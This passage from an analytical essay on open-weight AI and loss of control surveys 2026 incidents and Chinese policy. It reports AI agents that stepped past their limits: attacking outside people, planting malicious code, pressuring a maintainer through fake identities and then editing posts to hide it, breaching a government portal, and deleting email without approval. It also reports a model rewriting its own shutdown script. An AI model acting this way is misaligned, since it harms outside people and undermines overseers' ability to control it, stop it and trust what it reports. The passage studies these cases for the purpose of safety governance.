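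GLM-5.2 was already public, so its usefulness shows that defenders benefit from some good open models. It does not show that the weights of every more powerful model should be released too, because attackers would also get them. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought the intruder might be running on an open-weight model. OpenAI expects open models to reach similar abilities soon. If they trail closed models by four to ten months, as recent estimates suggest, then by May 2027 at the latest, people could download a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was in July 2026.

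### The British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks when, on 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

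In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

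AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking, which was common practice in such tests, so the agents had not escaped. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had the information they needed.

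Commentators disagreed over whether the incident was a loss of control. IT Brief UK quoted an engineer, Waseem Ahmed, who considered it goal-seeking behaviour rather than loss of control in the popular sense. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* took the opposite view in its title. They could disagree about this while agreeing on every fact. As Ahmed said, the agent was pursuing its assigned task, but it was also doing something its operators did not want or know about. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, so this was a brief and recoverable loss of control.

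Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise, so it might have mistakenly believed they were not real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. They stopped just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, although it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

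Thorstad was encouraged when GPT-4o gave sensible answers to a direct moral question. Mythos 5 also gave sensible answers but then attacked anyway, which is a serious problem for the hope that moral knowledge learned from text will restrain an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in something like motivated reasoning, because every clearly invalid argument they found in its answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed it to continue. They suspect that its training had favoured finishing tasks, but could not confirm this without access to the training data.

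They also ran eight closed models through 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
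| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect score is less impressive than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same habits might have attacked. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much the models' behaviour had improved. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fake.

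### Agents doing ordinary work

In both July incidents, testers had told agents to hack something, with safeguards off. A breach in Australia seems to have begun with a more ordinary task. In September, CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reported that an agent had obtained public and non-public files from a government site. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours studying public traces of this and related activity. They concluded that the agents had probably been asked to look up health statistics and other data, possibly as part of a test, and had worked around their restrictions when they couldn't find the data. This is the closest known parallel to the accounting agent, and it also involved a closed developer.

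Home users had similar problems with OpenClaw, free agent software that became popular in early 2026. A user connects it to a model of their choice, gives it access to email, files and messaging apps, and leaves it running. In February Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta, described telling her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It started deleting them without approval, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. She thought the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed a long history to save space, which would mean the scaffold was at least part of the cause.

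The same month, an OpenClaw agent submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking his character. The agent's anonymous operator later told Shambaugh that they had not ordered the attack, although they had given the agent a combative personality. They also said they had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

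OpenClaw's code is open, but it works with both closed and open-weight models, so these two cases are evidence about open agent software, not open weights. They do show that few barriers keep careless or mischievous users from using a powerful model. Neither Yue nor the operator asked for the harm or needed technical skill beyond installing a program.

Whitehead (2026), in *ISS*, describes a breach of a North African government technology authority in which attackers used AI agents and exposed more than 300,000 national identity records. This was deliberate misuse, whatever model they ran, but it would count as evidence about open weights only if investigators could identify the model, which is difficult when no provider has a record of the requests.

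### Incidents that nobody sees

The best-documented cases of agents attacking outsiders on their own all involve closed models. The most capable models are closed, and their developers give them the hardest tests and keep searchable records, which could explain this pattern even if open-weight agents are no safer.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much those records matter. After checking about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, Anthropic announced in July that Claude models had broken into outside systems three times. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected it by mistake. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts it had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic took about seven months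 to notice the January break-in even though it had a record of everything its agent did, and nobody can make such a search for a model that people run on their own machines.

Victims can report what happened to them, as Hugging Face did, but they usually cannot tell what caused it. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations partly because both had found the same stolen passwords. If a small firm's agent had done the same thing using downloaded weights, its owner might never have noticed or might have kept quiet, and the police would have kept looking for a criminal. Some accidents with open-weight agents may therefore already be recorded as ordinary hacking.

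The lack of reported accidents with open-weight agents proves little. Suppose there have been either no serious accidents or 20, and that the two possibilities initially seem equally likely. If each accident has a 2% chance of being traced to an open-weight model and reported, the chance that none of the 20 would be reported is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The lack of reports should then lower the probability of 20 accidents only from 50% to 40%. If each accident instead had a 50% chance of being traced and reported, the lack of reports would almost rule out 20 accidents.

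Closed developers also disclose incidents incompletely. OpenAI decided which questions the outside researchers could investigate, and Forlini notes that the company did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the Australian breach to June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Majid and colleagues, working only from public information, could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data, because some traces had disappeared.

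Some of the companies that host the largest open models may be able to supply part of the missing evidence by searching their own logs for agents that attacked outsiders, as Anthropic did. Customers might object to the loss of privacy, and the searches would miss models run on private machines. But if several large hosts searched millions of agent runs and found no attacks, that would be much better evidence than the present lack of reports.

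## Chinese open-weight releases and Chinese scientists' red lines

China is a test case for whether fear of losing control of AI leads people to oppose open weights. Kyle Chan observes in *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI* that Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI overwhelmingly dominate open models. Yet several of China's best-known scientists and Z.AI's chief executive have signed warnings that people could lose control of AI.

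### Five red lines from Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 as meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first one with Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, 24 experts signed a joint statement, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should:

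- have the ability to make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly approve and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

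The red lines on copying, power and deception concern AI acting on its own, while the one on weapons concerns misuse. The red line on cyberattacks could cover either. The accounting agent would have crossed it if its break-in had caused large enough losses.

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with Yao and Zhang. The other Chinese signatories named in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University. Signatories from AI companies included Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI. According to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment analysis, Fu, Xue and Yao have formal roles in CnAISDA, a network of institutions that represents China abroad on AI safety and advises its government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026)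 quotes another signatory, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, telling the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term.

The Beijing statement does not mention open weights, but some of its recommendations are hard to reconcile with them. The signatories wanted governments to register the most powerful models and to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". They also wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. The scientists at the first dialogue had gone further. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reports their recommendation to terminate any system that crossed a red line, "including all copies", which would be impossible once thousands of people had downloaded the model.

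The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, added that a developer would need a safety case once its model's abilities passed an early-warning threshold. A safety case is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories, who included Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, did not think that tests before deployment would be enough, so IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also recommends monitoring models after deployment and safely shutting down any used outside their intended setting. An open-weight developer could write a safety case, but it could not monitor or shut down other people's copies.

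In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists shifted from future dangers to present ones, writing that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for an international body to help verify that AI systems stay within the red lines, and for research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI in April, warned at a Shanghai conference that July that self-improving AI could escape control.

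The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, put misuse first. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises its main warning, that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some hacking abilities that only states had before. The signatories mentioned loss of control near the end, as one of the challenges ahead. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang had all signed much stronger warnings about loss of control, so their views on it were already public, and they probably emphasised hacking because they expected it to become a problem sooner.

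### Official policy on open models and human control

Chinese officials also discuss open weights and loss of control, but mostly as separate subjects. In September 2025 TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, to which Alibaba and Huawei contributed. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that flaws in an open model would spread to products built on it, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

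It addressed loss of control elsewhere, recommending that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that systems have "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Whoever runs a downloaded model would hold those controls, so they would be of little use to the owner of the small firm, who did not know that her agent was breaking into a bank.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came closer to connecting the two subjects. In a list of model risks, TC260 noted that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy at once. Two items later, it warned that models may break rules to finish a task, take unauthorised permissions and resources, and deceive the people testing them. It cited reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts and others that broke out of tests into real systems. Together,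 these items give good reason to think that open release makes a misaligned model harder to stop. But TC260 also criticised closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards, and it made promoting innovation its first priority.

These frameworks are guidance without the force of law, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expected regulators to judge companies against the latest one.

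State experts have not treated loss of control as urgent, though they pay it more attention than they used to. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

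President Xi Jinping has called for both openness and control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he urged people to "encourage open-source" and warned about the pace of AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In Washington that September, he said that AI must stay under human control. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that his foreign ministry had recently dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering". In its account of Xi's meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen in November, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). TC260 had used the same phrase in its September framework.

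That phrase is weaker evidence of the agent view than it sounds. DigiChina's *Forum* compares it with an essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. In that essay, human control seems to include preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI, which someone could want even if AI had no aims of its own. Sheehan and Singer add that, for the party, an AI outside human control would also be outside the party's control.

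In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight". One of the ministry's stated aims is to prevent misuse, but the draft treats open-source exports, which are the hardest to reverse, more leniently than other exports of the listed technologies.

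### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

The fullest Chinese attempt to deal with both subjects is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues wrote it as a companion to a more general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many procedures in the general framework assume that a developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it. Tse and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management, from identifying dangers to governing the model after release, and replaced the procedures that fail once the weights are public.

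They ask developers to judge a model on four things: where people might deploy it, who or what might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. They give no formula for combining these, but a model crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three exceeds society's ability to withstand it. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in a few years, once banks and hospitals have better defences. For a given ability, the threshold should be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot control who uses an open model or where.

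Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of user, from ordinary people to organisations with as much money and expertise as a developer. A professional team could remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, and an ordinary user could then run it and do harm. Developers should therefore test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could make, and test again after any major change to the model's training or tools. A model well behind the best closed ones would need lighter checks, while one that surpassed them would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit.

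The results put a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after hostile modification | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Release in stages, or only to approved users or through an interface |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend the release and reassess |

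Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is their example of a staged release. Z.AI first gave the model to vetted security partners, then widened access through its interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It gave dual-use risks as the reason, meaning that abilities useful for defence could also help attackers.

Developers have to add most safeguards before release. Tse and colleagues favour filtering the training data, though users can still supply the missing information through a search tool. They also recommend publishing guard models, which screen requests and answers, to prevent accidents among people who leave them on. For safeguards after release, they rely heavily on the sites that host models, but they admit that restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions.

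Tse and colleagues' framework treats loss of control as a reason to stop a release. It adopts the red lines of the general framework, which cover loss of control, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and large-scale manipulation. But its list of risks that openness makes worse contains only misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues left out loss of control because they found "no substantial evidence" that open release exacerbates it compared with closed release, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

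The two decisions are compatible. A red line limits the total danger a model may pose, while the list concerns marginal risk, the part that openness adds. A developer could refuse to publish a model that evades human control because nobody should deploy it, open or closed.

The omission is harder to reconcile with the rest of the framework. Tse and colleagues list misalignment as a possible source of harm, and they write that open weights widen the range of sources in every category. They also expect flaws, including an ability to game monitoring, to spread when many products depend on one open model. Later, when discussing governance, they warn of models that form a harmful intention while their visible answers stay compliant, and they ask developers to disclose whether anyone monitors the full reasoning.

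Tse and colleagues' method can be applied to the accounting agent. Open weights let the owner run it with any permissions she likes, its tendency to work around obstacles is a misalignment, and its developer can neither see the break-in nor stop it. Tse and colleagues count the developer's inability to monitor or recall a model against open weights when a criminal is responsible. The same reasoning applies when nobody is, although an agent that breaks into one bank is still a long way from escaping everybody's control.

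Their phrase could mean that researchers compared open and closed release and found no difference, or that they hardly looked for one. The second meaning is closer to the truth, because most risk assessments of open models never measured loss of control.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

In late November 2026, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% of tests with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who use the model through DeepSeek's service get the safeguards automatically, but those who download it have to supply their own.

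This result shows that a tendency to resist shutdown can be more than three times as common in the form that open release makes available, which is the kind of evidence Tse and colleagues promised to consider. It does not prove that open release makes a loss of control more likely, because the figures concern one company's model, and it is much easier for a model to tamper with a script in a test than to evade people determined to stop it. A closed version would hardly be reassuring either, with a rate of 12%.

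About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, but it now decides separately whether to put a model online and whether to publish its weights. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. The summary also refers to the red-line categories in the general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which include loss of control.

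DeepSeek's separate approval is a sensible response to the difference between 40% and 12%, whether or not the test prompted it. Its comparison with other models is less helpful here, because a new model would seem to add no risk if it resisted shutdown as often as one already available.

Alibaba and Moonshot have said less publicly about autonomy, and neither is widely known to have a comparable policy. Concordia AI's October headline about Moonshot concerned its efforts to curb cyber offence, which is a misuse problem. Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* listed among the main developments of early 2025. These commitments can help hold a company to account later, but they don't show how likely its managers think a loss of control is.

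### Why the warnings and the releases coexist

Chinese AI companies differ in their support for scientists' warnings. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found no signatory from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud to a public call for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and has public support. Zhang Peng of Z.AI did sign the call. He had also signed the Beijing red lines, and his company has since published the weights of some of the world's most capable open models.

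Signing a statement requires little commitment, and Z.AI has strong reasons to publish its weights. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) estimates that training a leading open model costs around $200 million, so companies need some other return from giving it away. For a little-known laboratory, one return is publicity. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds several strategies for making money from open models but considers their long-term prospects uncertain. Commercial interest can also favour closed models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* describes a visit to China in May, during which technicians from Moonshot said that their researchers preferred open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models.

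The Chinese government benefits more clearly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* points out that open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and that people who build on them may view China more favorably. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models help China's chip industry and spread its technical standards to developing countries. The foundation also expects that Beijing may introduce tiered rules for riskier models. Strategic and commercial motives explain much of why Chinese weights are public, but not how someone who fears losing control of AI justifies publishing them.

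One justification is that the red lines are about future systems. The Beijing signatories wanted tests ready before there was "a meaningful risk" of crossing the lines, which implies they saw no such risk in March 2024. The state think tank's low ranking rests on the same assumption. By July 2025, however, the Shanghai signatories were describing systems that already existed, and Fudan University's researchers had shown open-weight models copying themselves on instruction. Under the Beijing line, no AI system should be *able* to copy itself without human approval and help. That line is now relevant to existing models, though whether the Fudan models crossed it depends on how much of the researchers' scaffold counts as help.

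The remaining justification is that open release does not add to the danger. It is the only one stated explicitly in a document that an open-weight developer helped write, and it reconciles Zhang's signatures with his company's releases better than the others do. It also benefits Z.AI, which would have had to accept tighter limits on its own products if the framework's conclusion had been the opposite. But Concordia AI, which works on safety, endorsed the same finding, so Z.AI's interest is probably not the whole explanation.

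The Chinese case counts against the idea that belief in loss of control separates supporters of open weights from opponents. Z.AI's leaders have publicly accepted that AI could escape human control, both in statements they signed and in the red lines their company adopted, yet they still publish their models. The case better fits a narrower claim, that people's views on release depend on whether they think openness makes losing control more likely. If Tse and colleagues added loss of control to their list, open models would warrant more caution under their own rules.

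The Chinese government encourages companies to publish weights, and those companies compete with richer American rivals. A developer might therefore publish despite serious worries about loss of control, so a release is not clear evidence of what the developer believes. So far, Z.AI has attributed its caution over GLM-5.3 to the risk of misuse. Its red line on loss of control will be properly tested when a model with an acceptable risk of misuse repeatedly resists shutdown, and the company has to decide whether to withhold the weights for that reason alone.
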